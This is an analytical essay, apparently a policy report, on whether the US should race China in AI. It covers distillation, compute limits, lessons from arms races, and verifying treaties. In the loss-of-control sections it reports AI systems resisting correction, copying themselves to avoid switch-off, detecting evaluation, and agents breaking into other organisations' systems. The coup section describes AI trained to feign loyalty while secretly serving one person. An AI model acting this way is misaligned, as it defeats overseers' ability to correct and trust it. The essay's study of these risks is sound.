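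The result depends heavily on the 16-to-one ratio in computing power between leading companies. Sixteen is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out to about 3.25 months per doubling. Counted by country, the American advantage is only about five to one, which by the same rule would explain a lead of about seven and a half months and leave nothing for drafting to explain. The ratio between leading companies is the better guide, because China's chips are spread across many competing firms. Even so, the 13 months are a calculation, and nobody has seen Chinese developers as a group work without drafting.

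ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, comes closest to a test. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. In a separate review of the evidence, Epoch AI guessed that distillation saves a developer several times its computing power, but probably less than ten times.

Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers and American labs also distil from one another. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique". China's researchers are among the best, but American developers read the same papers, so published ideas help both sides. Only the follower gains by distilling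 from a stronger model.

### Limiting the leader's computing power

One kind of slowdown would limit the computing power that American developers use for research, or how far they let AI automate that research. American models would then improve more slowly. Chinese developers would still have their own chips and would close part of the gap.

Rivals would close less of the gap than one might expect, because each step up in ability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last one. If a doubling is worth 3.25 months, American developers who gave up half their computing power would lose 3.25 months of the lead that computing power gives them. The final gap also depends on how much distillation would help rivals. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is two doublings, or 6.5 months. But a follower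 that learns from a slower leader may have less to copy, so distillation might instead keep closing half of whatever gap there is. The table shows both cases, in months.

| Computing power the Americans keep | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if distillation is always worth 6.5 months | Lead if distillation always closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 9.75 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
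| A quarter | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 |

This agrees with the ChinaTalk analyst's judgment that such limits would use up a large part of the lead but probably not all of it. A moderate cut leaves the Americans ahead in both cases, but a cut of three quarters could erase the lead entirely.

### Delaying the leader's releases

A government could instead let developers keep building at full speed but require them to test each new model for longer before releasing it to the public. The leader would continue to progress, and the follower would get its examples later.

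Suppose the follower is seven months behind the leader with drafting and would be 13 months behind without it. In month 24, the leader finishes a new model and releases it at once. The follower's model is then as good as the leader's was in month 17. Without drafting, it would be only as good as the leader's was in month 11.

Now suppose the leader holds every model back for six months. In month 24, the newest model on sale is a month-18 model. The follower is still seven months behind the best model it can learn from, so it has a month-11 model, which is no better than it could have built alone. Customers see the same seven-month gap as before, but the leader's newest unreleased model is 13 months ahead of the follower's instead of seven.

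The follower would not fall further behind immediately. For the first six months the leader would release nothing new, while the follower kept learning from the models already on sale. If it continued at its old pace, it would come within a month of the best of those models. Newspapers would probably report that China had caught up, although the leader's unreleased models would still be seven months ahead. A government might then abandon the policy just before it began to work.

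Delaying only the release of new models does not slow the growth of AI capability, so the ChinaTalk analyst does not count it as pacing. It helps mainly against misuse and much less against loss of control, since the company would still be using its newest models in-house. Those unreleased models would also be more worth stealing.

### What could keep Chinese developers going

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that even if American companies pulled ahead again, China had shown it could close the gap quickly. If Graylin's estimate of two to three months were right, even the moderate cut in the table would use up the lead.

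Chinese developers can also use American hardware. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle others, and rent many more in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers and bring it home.

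The US Commerce Department tried to close that route in November 2026 with a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. Rented machines provide about a third of the computing power that China can use to train its most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. By the end of 2028, each tenth of this rented computing power that the rule blocks would set back China's supply for such training by a little over a month. But the rule exempts computing power used only to recommend content, an exemption that companies could use as cover, and middlemen already help Chinese firms get round existing controls. It is also unclear how firmly the department will enforce the rule.

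The early effects suggest that Chinese developers do depend on these supplies. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November but fell behind schedule. Lin also cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its computing power abroad. Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation, according to the same article. Tencent's president also admitted that its model training would slow down, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

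In the longer run, the controls may make China more independent. Graylin argues that they speed up the development of Chinese chips, and that the United States will have less leverage as the two industries separate. That work has far to go. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a type of fast memory that AI chips need, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years and was less sure about later years.

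American companies are trying to stop distillation, which could change the effect of a slowdown. Anthropic now hides more of its models' reasoning and says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 percent less data, though it expects them to find ways round its defences. Companies cannot hide everything, because a coding model runs tests and edits files on the customer's own computer, where the customer can record each step. The Council on Foreign Relations also doubts that the United States can fully stop distillation.

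If the companies nevertheless succeed in blocking copying, Chinese models would fall towards 13 months behind, but after that their progress would no longer depend on the pace of American releases. The Hindustan Times article on copying compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Zhang gave a similar reason for abandoning distillation, saying that it could at best narrow the gap. A leader that wanted to stop once, for up to a year, would therefore do better to block copying, while one that wanted to go more slowly for many years might do better to allow it. Even then, a follower with its own researchers would eventually pass a leader that stopped altogether.

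### How Chinese developers and officials treat safety

Chinese developers might also slow down because they are worried themselves, though until recently they published little to suggest that they were. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, of which only 3.6 percent came with a safety report from the developer. When the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

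By the end of 2026 the leading Chinese companies were doing more about safety. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of the most serious risks, and DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights in stages. These measures concern testing and release, and don't slow the research itself.

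Chinese officials are planning an AI law, and a government framework published in September 2026 added loss of control to its list of risks. Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, called AI safety "not a problem one company, industry or country can tackle alone". Thorbecke adds that officials publicly dismiss fears of human extinction as American scaremongering. She thinks Beijing's wish for control is a better reason to take its caution seriously, since a ruling party has little to gain from AI that nobody controls.

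Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, shows how worry about AI's risks and rivalry can go together. He said that countries would have to work together on AI systems that improve themselves, to keep everyone safe, not only the people of one country. Yet when Elon Musk predicted in June that China would match the best American model by early 2027, Tang answered that it "won't take that long".

Smaller Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to keep going. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are not profitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. Ivan Su of the financial firm Morningstar says that for them "stalling out is an existential risk". So they would probably not slow down just because American companies did, even if their leaders share some of the same fears. The Chinese government has more freedom to hold them back, and it already does so in one way, by requiring companies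 to get approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Washington now allows the sale, but the Chinese government wants companies to use Chinese chips.

### How large a lead is enough

Amodei would let democracies slow down by no more than their lead, so someone has to decide when the lead is large enough to use. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from the policies they supported that they believed "the larger, the better". Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, roughly two to three times the present one.

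Qian argues that no measured gap would settle the matter, because people who fear losing to China also point to its engineers, electricity and data, or to how widely its companies use AI. She thinks that much of this is wrong or has little to do with building the best models. Of 100 Chinese researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use the extra power for AI. And Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of the text on the web, so developers in both countries train on much the same material.

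She concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation. One could answer that a large lead is sensible when neither side can see inside the other's laboratories, and when AI that speeds up its own development might turn a few months into a decisive advantage. But this answer sets no upper limit on the lead, so it would justify the same caution at 24 months as at seven.

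### When the rival was far behind

People have continued to fear a rival after the facts no longer justified it, as happened with the atomic bomb. Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that he would get an atomic bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. As late as 1942 James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing the American project, thought that the Germans might be as much as a year ahead.

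In fact the German army gave up its leading role that year because it had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. German physicists continued on a small scale and never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission led by the physicist Samuel Goudsmit found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon.

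The Americans did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the project only because he feared a German bomb, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, but almost everyone else stayed. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. By then American leaders wanted the bomb to end the war with Japan, and some were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

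American officials then made the opposite mistake. US intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. That bomb closely copied an American design that spies had passed on, an extreme case of a rival drafting behind the leader.

Fear of a "missile gap" began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. US intelligence soon warned that the Soviets might have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. In September 1961, after studying photographs from the first spy satellites, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States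 had several times as many.

Kennedy's administration went on building after it learned this. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 submarine-launched missiles. That year the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, admitted that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed such a large arsenal. He added that the Soviet build-up was partly a response to the American one.

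Satellites could correct the estimate because missile sites were large enough to photograph. Testers can similarly check the models that Chinese companies release, but not the ones they keep private, so a worried official can always suppose that a better unreleased one exists. A government that planned to use its lead could guard against this by deciding in advance how large a gap is enough and which tests will measure it.

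## Whether the winner's identity would decide the outcome

Even if China would overtake the United States should American developers slow down, racing is worth its dangers only if the winner gains lasting power, the winner can control the AI systems it has built, and an American winner would use them much better than a Chinese one.

### How a lead of months could become domination

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other strengths that would let its holder dominate the world. Most people who call for a race rely on this idea, whether or not they use the phrase. Mateusz, who wrote about it in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, says they tend to merge the claim that an AI system could give a superpower such an advantage with the claim that the United States could build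 one soon enough to justify the investment. He doubts the second claim, even if AI soon becomes a danger to civilisation, because an AI system might do enormous damage without reliably serving one side.

A short lead could grow if AI speeds up its own development. Amodei calls this a "runaway advantage". Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its AI starts to make research ten times faster. Over the next seven months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 70 months at the old pace, while its rival makes seven months' worth. Then the rival reaches the same point and speeds up too. The leader is now ahead by almost six years of progress at the old pace, but still by seven months on the calendar. If the leader's progress later slows because the easy improvements have run out, the rival catches up seven months after the slowdown.

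Self-improvement therefore makes a lead far more powerful without making it last. A lead lasts only if the leader stops the rival from following or the rival cannot follow at the same speed. Amodei thinks that China cannot, because it is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity and powerful AI will probably arrive within those years. However, Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think that spying would make any advantage short-lived.

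The most direct use of a lead would be military. Aschenbrenner expects a leader to use AI to hunt submarines, and Amodei fears that powerful AI could manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or hack the satellites that detect a launch. Such AI might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, without giving the victim a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response.

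A disarming strike would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 300 missile launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The attacker would have only about a 5 percent chance of destroying them all, and on average three would survive. A cyberattack on the command system might disable them all at once, so hacking may matter more than better missiles. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could defeat such attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. But even a groundless fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

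Economic growth is a slower route to dominance. Amodei has suggested that AI might allow growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. If the American economy grew by 15 percent a year and China's by 3 percent, a one-year lead would increase the American economy's size relative to China's by about 12 percent, and a two-year lead by about 25 percent. Tripling its relative size would take about ten years. A few months of faster growth would make a country richer but would not let it dictate to the other.

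Bauschard objects that people who say "China has the lead" seldom say in what. A country can have the best model and still lack the minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines needed to turn designs into drones. He would ask instead about particular abilities. If China could hack American weapons and infrastructure and the United States could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them, China would have a serious advantage, whichever country's models scored higher on tests.

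### What the winner does next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asked people who favour a race to explain what the winner would do with its lead. If the United States reached AGI a year or two before China, Chinese leaders would then know that AGI is possible, know more about how to build it, and have strong reason to hurry.

Gwern lists some things a country could do if it built powerful AI before China. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, or seek a United Nations ban on rival systems and bomb the Chinese mainland to enforce it. It could also license the technology to China, or enjoy the growth until China catches up. Few advocates of racing say which option they have in mind or why a government would go through with it. Asking the AI for a plan does not help if the only plans that would work are ones the country has already refused to carry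 out.

The atomic bomb is the obvious precedent. The American monopoly lasted four years and gave the United States less control over the Soviet Union than one might expect. In June 1948, during the monopoly, the Soviets blockaded West Berlin, and the Americans responded with an airlift. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own bomb. Gwern points out that an attack might in theory have preserved the monopoly, but that it was never going to happen.

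Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, compares AI with the atomic bomb in a letter that Sam Roggeveen discusses in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence. Unless the advantage is decisive at once, he sees no reason to think the United States would keep a monopoly on AI when it could not keep one on the bomb. Roggeveen adds that being first mattered a great deal in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb before the United States. Whether being first mattered as much in the Cold War is less clear. By the same reasoning, a lead of several months in AI would matter more if a war over Taiwan broke out during that time than if the superpowers stayed at peace.

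Mateusz doubts that an American government would use even a large advantage aggressively. The United States did not strike Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, when it might have stopped a rival from building up a nuclear arsenal. It failed to impose its will in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite overwhelming superiority. Hacking looks less drastic, but Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, took years of preparation, much of it spent learning about the target. China has far more engineers than Iran and would guard its AI projects closely. His argument about hacking has weakened since he wrote it, because AI agents have become much better at breaking into computer systems.

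The evidence on chips has also weakened his case. In 2025 he thought that China's computing capacity might match America's by late 2026, but it is only about a fifth as large. This matters because the most detailed answer to Gwern's question depends on chips. In a 2024 essay that Mateusz quotes, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would deny its rivals chips, build military superiority, and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. Eventually, its rivals would do better by accepting the offer than by competing. The plan involves no first strike, but it would take years, and the entente's lead would have to last that long.

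Gwern's question is harder for people who want to win than for people who only want to avoid losing. An American government may well be too reluctant to exploit a year's lead, but that does not show that a Chinese government would be. A country that fears domination only has to stay close enough to respond to whatever its rival builds, so it can be more cautious than a country that wants to dominate.

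### Whether anyone would control the machines

The owner's politics matter only if the AI does what the owner wants. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, argue that it would not. They say that developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so engineers can reward behaviour they like but cannot choose the aims that produce it. They conclude that a superintelligence would almost certainly want something its makers did not intend, and would use the world's resources to get it. They also argue that humans would have only one chance to get this right, because they could not correct an AI that outwitted them.

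Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it makes no difference whether superintelligence is built in California or Beijing, and they want governments to halt its development everywhere. The physicist Max Tegmark similarly called the contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one builds superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues are less certain that disaster would follow, but they see the same difficulty. When a system behaves well in training, its trainers know what it did but not why, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour. Tests may not reveal which aim the system has, since advanced systems such as GPT-6 Astra can often tell when they are being watched. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a system might resist correction even if it were not hostile to people. An attempt to switch off a superintelligence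 might fail, since it could copy itself elsewhere or persuade its operators to stop.

In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies were among the most experienced developers in the world and worked in a democracy, but this did not prevent the break-ins. Rendall and colleagues cite reports by METR, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when this helps them earn a reward.

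These incidents show that an owner can fail to control its machines without noticing right away. They do not show that control is impossible, since the agents were mostly trying to succeed at a task and the developers had time to respond. A machine that was better at hiding its actions would leave them less time.

The usual reply is that controlling AI takes care and time, and that some owners would take more care than others. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects will run the risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". This is optimistic, given that American companies' agents broke into other people's systems that year. Bauschard also sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI could escape human control and his assumption that China's AI will obey the state.

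The two views are compatible if control is possible but uncertain. Amodei can fear losing control of AI and also fear what China would do with AI it did control. But this reply is then an argument against haste, because it makes control depend on having enough time, and a race leaves less time. A careful owner that races may therefore end up no safer than a careless one.

A bad owner could still do harm even if his control over the machines were weak. A ruler could use machines that mostly obey to repress and imprison people for years before the machines stopped obeying, and his eventual loss of control would not undo that harm.

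### How different Chinese rule would be

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among dangerous owners of powerful AI because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarian rule may be the default outcome in China and in other autocracies that buy its surveillance technology. He would treat the worst uses of AI for repression as crimes against humanity.

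Hong Kong shows how the Chinese Communist Party has treated a free society under its control. In 1984, China promised to leave the city's way of life unchanged for 50 years after its return in 1997. In 2020, after large protests, Beijing imposed a national security law, and in 2024 a court sentenced 45 opposition figures to prison for their part in an unofficial primary election. Taiwan's 23 million people have reason to expect something similar if China could take the island without a serious fight.

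AI could also make such rule last. An obedient robot army would prevent coups and revolts, as Aschenbrenner argued. Until now, death has also limited how long a dictator could rule. Mao Zedong's policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and China did not abandon much of his programme until after he died in 1976. Machines would not grow old, and a ruler could instruct them to enforce his programme after his death. If a dictatorship could last for thousands of years, even a small chance of one would matter a great deal.

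Others think it matters less whether China or the United States wins. Mateusz found no clear sign that the Chinese Communist Party wants the kind of AI that would give it world domination. It seems more interested in particular uses of the technology. He cites David Kang, a scholar of East Asian politics, who argues that China has historically sought to lead its region without conquering it. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

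Much of the value of safe AI would also survive a Chinese victory. People would still want cures for diseases and cheap energy, and so would the Chinese government. The Chinese Communist Party has presided over an enormous fall in poverty at home. People in Brazil or Kenya might notice little difference between a Chinese victory and an American one, provided that the winner sold them useful AI and didn't try to run their country.

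But the aims a government states while others can resist it are weak evidence of what it would do if nobody could. China kept its promise to Hong Kong better when it was weaker. Kang's argument concerns a China whose power was limited, and a decisive advantage would remove those limits. The fair conclusion is that a Chinese victory would be much worse for some people, such as the Taiwanese and Chinese dissidents, and that its effect on everyone else would depend on how far the party's power reached and how long it lasted.

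### Whether a democratic owner would stay democratic

People usually compare China's government with American democracy as it is supposed to work. Amodei himself thinks that AI could let a democratic government get around the safeguards that stop it from using its army and spies against its own citizens, and that some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

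In a 2025 Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how AI could enable a coup. In their simplest case, a head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. He could do this gradually, presenting each replacement as a way to save money or to keep up with China.

A plotter could also hide his control. The head of an AI company might have its systems train their successors to appear loyal to the law while secretly serving him. If the armed forces then bought the new systems, he could turn them against the government. He would not need to control all the armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

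A few people might have sole access to the most capable systems for some months and could use them to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons at a level nobody else could match. The danger is greatest when one project is far ahead and keeps its best models secret, which is also what a decisive win in the race would look like. In reply to Aschenbrenner, Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home as well as protect the country from foreign ones.

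Such a plotter would also have to trust his AI systems completely, with few other people able to check them. An attempted coup could therefore let AI systems with aims of their own take power. People who worry mainly about tyranny and people who worry mainly about loss of control share an interest in ensuring that no small group can command the most capable systems alone.

### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

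In early 2026 the US Department of Defense had a dispute about these limits with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* recounts. After talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk". The label lets the department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

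The word "lawful" was less reassuring than it sounded, because the mass recording of public conversations that Amodei had warned about in January was probably legal.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon later the same day. Altman wrote that the department agreed with OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three red lines, Anthropic's two and a ban on high-stakes automated decisions. The company said its contract had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

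The published clauses are weaker than the red lines. The contract allows "all lawful purposes". It bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. The company also runs its own safety filters and keeps the models in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

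Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim that the deal prevented mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The department also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The criticism may have helped bring about these improvements, but outsiders still cannot check how the department uses the models.

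Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms tested whether competition protects the public from a powerful owner, with mixed results. The Pentagon had another supplier within hours, so a single company's refusal could not deny the government powerful AI. But OpenAI claimed the same red lines as Anthropic, asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a risk. If all the leading companies had held to the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, build its own models or use weaker ones.

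Anthropic sued, and in the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different rule, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the label depended on what the company did, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to block tasks the department considered necessary.

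That reasoning could apply to any developer that builds limits into its models, including OpenAI with its safety filters. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served presidents of both parties, wrote in an October court filing that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department disliked could bring the same label. They also argued that Hegseth had announced his decision before finding reasons for it, since his formal determination came four days later.

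The case is not over. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government asked the full appeals court on 18 November not to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

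The Pentagon's side has a serious argument. Voters elect the president, not the head of Anthropic, and a company that could decide which missions the army's software will perform would hold a power that nobody gave it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's warning about company leaders with hidden control over military systems supports this concern. Amodei would answer that Congress should set the limits, and he has called for new laws against AI-powered abuses. Until Congress sets them, the limits will depend on either the executive's judgment or the company's.

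The dispute also shows how the two possible owners differ. The American government punished a company for refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and weapons, as critics of the owners argument would predict. The company then sued the government, won in one court, lost in another and went on selling its products, while former officials publicly defended it. A Chinese company in the same position could not expect any of that. Checks on an American owner therefore exist but work slowly, and a government with a decisive advantage in AI might not wait for them.

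### What the answers do to the numbers

In the numerical example, a safe win by the United States was worth 1, a safe win by the rival was worth v, and racing was the better choice if v was below about 0.64. The value of v depends on how likely the winner's advantage is to last and on how bad lasting rule by the rival would be. Let L be the chance that the advantage lasts and w the value of a world under the rival's lasting rule. Suppose that if the advantage does not last, the world is worth the same whoever came first. Then

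v = 1 − L(1 − w).

Someone who puts w at 0.2 and is sure that the advantage would last gets a v of 0.2, and should race. If the advantage has a 50% chance of lasting, v rises to 0.6 and racing is only slightly better. If it has a 25% chance, v is 0.8 and slowing down is better. So a person can think that permanent Chinese rule would be terrible and still oppose a race, because they expect the first country's advantage to fade.

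A risk of tyranny at home lowers the value of an American win below 1. The table shows how likely a lasting advantage must be for racing to be the better choice if an American win is worth 1 and if it is worth 0.7.

| Value of the rival's lasting rule (w) | American win worth 1 | American win worth 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as bad as a disaster | 36% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 71% | Racing is never better |

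Doubts about American democracy matter little to someone who thinks lasting Chinese rule would be as bad as extinction, and much more to someone who thinks it would be bad but bearable.

The risk of losing control does not change v, which compares only safe wins, but it does change how likely a safe win is. In the example, the United States comes first 90 percent of the time if it races and 60 percent if it slows down. Even someone who puts v at 0 should therefore race only if the chance of avoiding disaster when racing is at least two-thirds of the chance when slowing down.

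If the chance of disaster is 50 percent at any speed, racing is better for any v below 1, because slowing down gives up the lead without reducing the risk. If slowing down would cut that chance to 25 percent, slowing down is at least as good as racing for anyone who puts v at 0 or higher. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, any win is worth 0 at either speed, and the only choice that matters is whether anyone builds the machines at all.

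## Whether rivals can make and check an agreement

A government that could be sure its rival had slowed down would not have to choose between racing and letting the rival win. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to keep talking about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but had not agreed to limit how fast either side develops it. Both would have to want such a limit, and each would have to be able to tell whether the other was keeping to it.

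An agreement could limit the size of training runs, the number of chips each side holds, or the use of AI to build better AI. Large training runs are the easiest of these to detect, and research done by AI is the hardest.

### Training runs and chips

Training the most capable models takes very many chips running for months. Suppose a treaty banned any training run larger than 10 million chip-days, which is 100,000 chips running for 100 days. To cheat, a government would need a data centre that other governments did not know about. The table shows how long a run of that size would take at hidden sites of different sizes, if each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling.

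| Hidden chips | Electricity needed | Time to finish the banned run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 100 days |
| 20,000 | 30 megawatts | 500 days |
| 5,000 | 7.5 megawatts | 5.5 years |

The largest site would use as much electricity as about 125,000 American homes, and satellites could photograph its cooling equipment and power lines. The smallest site could pass for an ordinary factory, but a training run there would take years. A government would therefore struggle to cheat both quickly and secretly.

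Better training methods weaken this protection. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a government with 5,000 hidden chips could wait two years and then match the banned model in 500 days, taking less than three and a half years in total instead of five and a half. The treaty would have to lower its limit regularly, and the two sides would have to agree on each reduction.

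Inspectors could also look for hidden sites by counting chips. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could use a register to track each chip from the factory to a data centre. But the register would start with gaps, because Chinese developers already use smuggled chips. If China held a million chips and 2 percent were missing from the register, those 20,000 would be enough for the 500-day run in the table. A count of the chips in China would also leave out those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and Singapore.

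Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the declared runs. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If one chip in 100 had taken part in a secret run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But the chips would have to resist tampering by a government that owned them and could take them apart.

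Even good inspections can miss what a government does not declare. Before 1991, international inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings at the same complex. The inspectors learned of this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

### AI that builds AI

A hidden site too small to train a leading model could still run many copies of an existing one, and those copies could search for better training methods. The model would fit on a few hard drives. Foreign inspectors might not notice the research until the country used the results in a larger training run or a new product.

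Embedded evaluators could detect more of this, because a company's records show which chips serve customers and which run experiments. But they see only the company that lets them in, and a government could move the forbidden work elsewhere. The United States and China would also have to admit each other's inspectors, or neutral ones, to the places where they most fear theft.

Rival governments have accepted resident inspectors before. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. They could check what left the factory without learning how it was built. Gate inspections would not work at a data centre, because its products leave as data, and inspectors could not tell a new model from any other encrypted file.

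Staff may be a better source of evidence about violations. In 1972 the Soviet Union joined a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no inspections. Western governments learned how large the secret Soviet programme was only after one of its scientists defected in 1989. A treaty on AI could protect engineers who report violations and let inspectors interview them. However, as AI does more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people, so fewer could reveal it.

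In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an agreement survives only if rivals notice cheating soon enough. A hidden training run might take more than a year, which would give intelligence agencies a reasonable chance of finding it. Secret research by AI could produce results within months. Governments could therefore enforce a limit on large training runs more easily than a limit on research by AI, though supporters of pacing worry most about the research.

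### The Washington summit

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump then hosted Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must always stay under human control.

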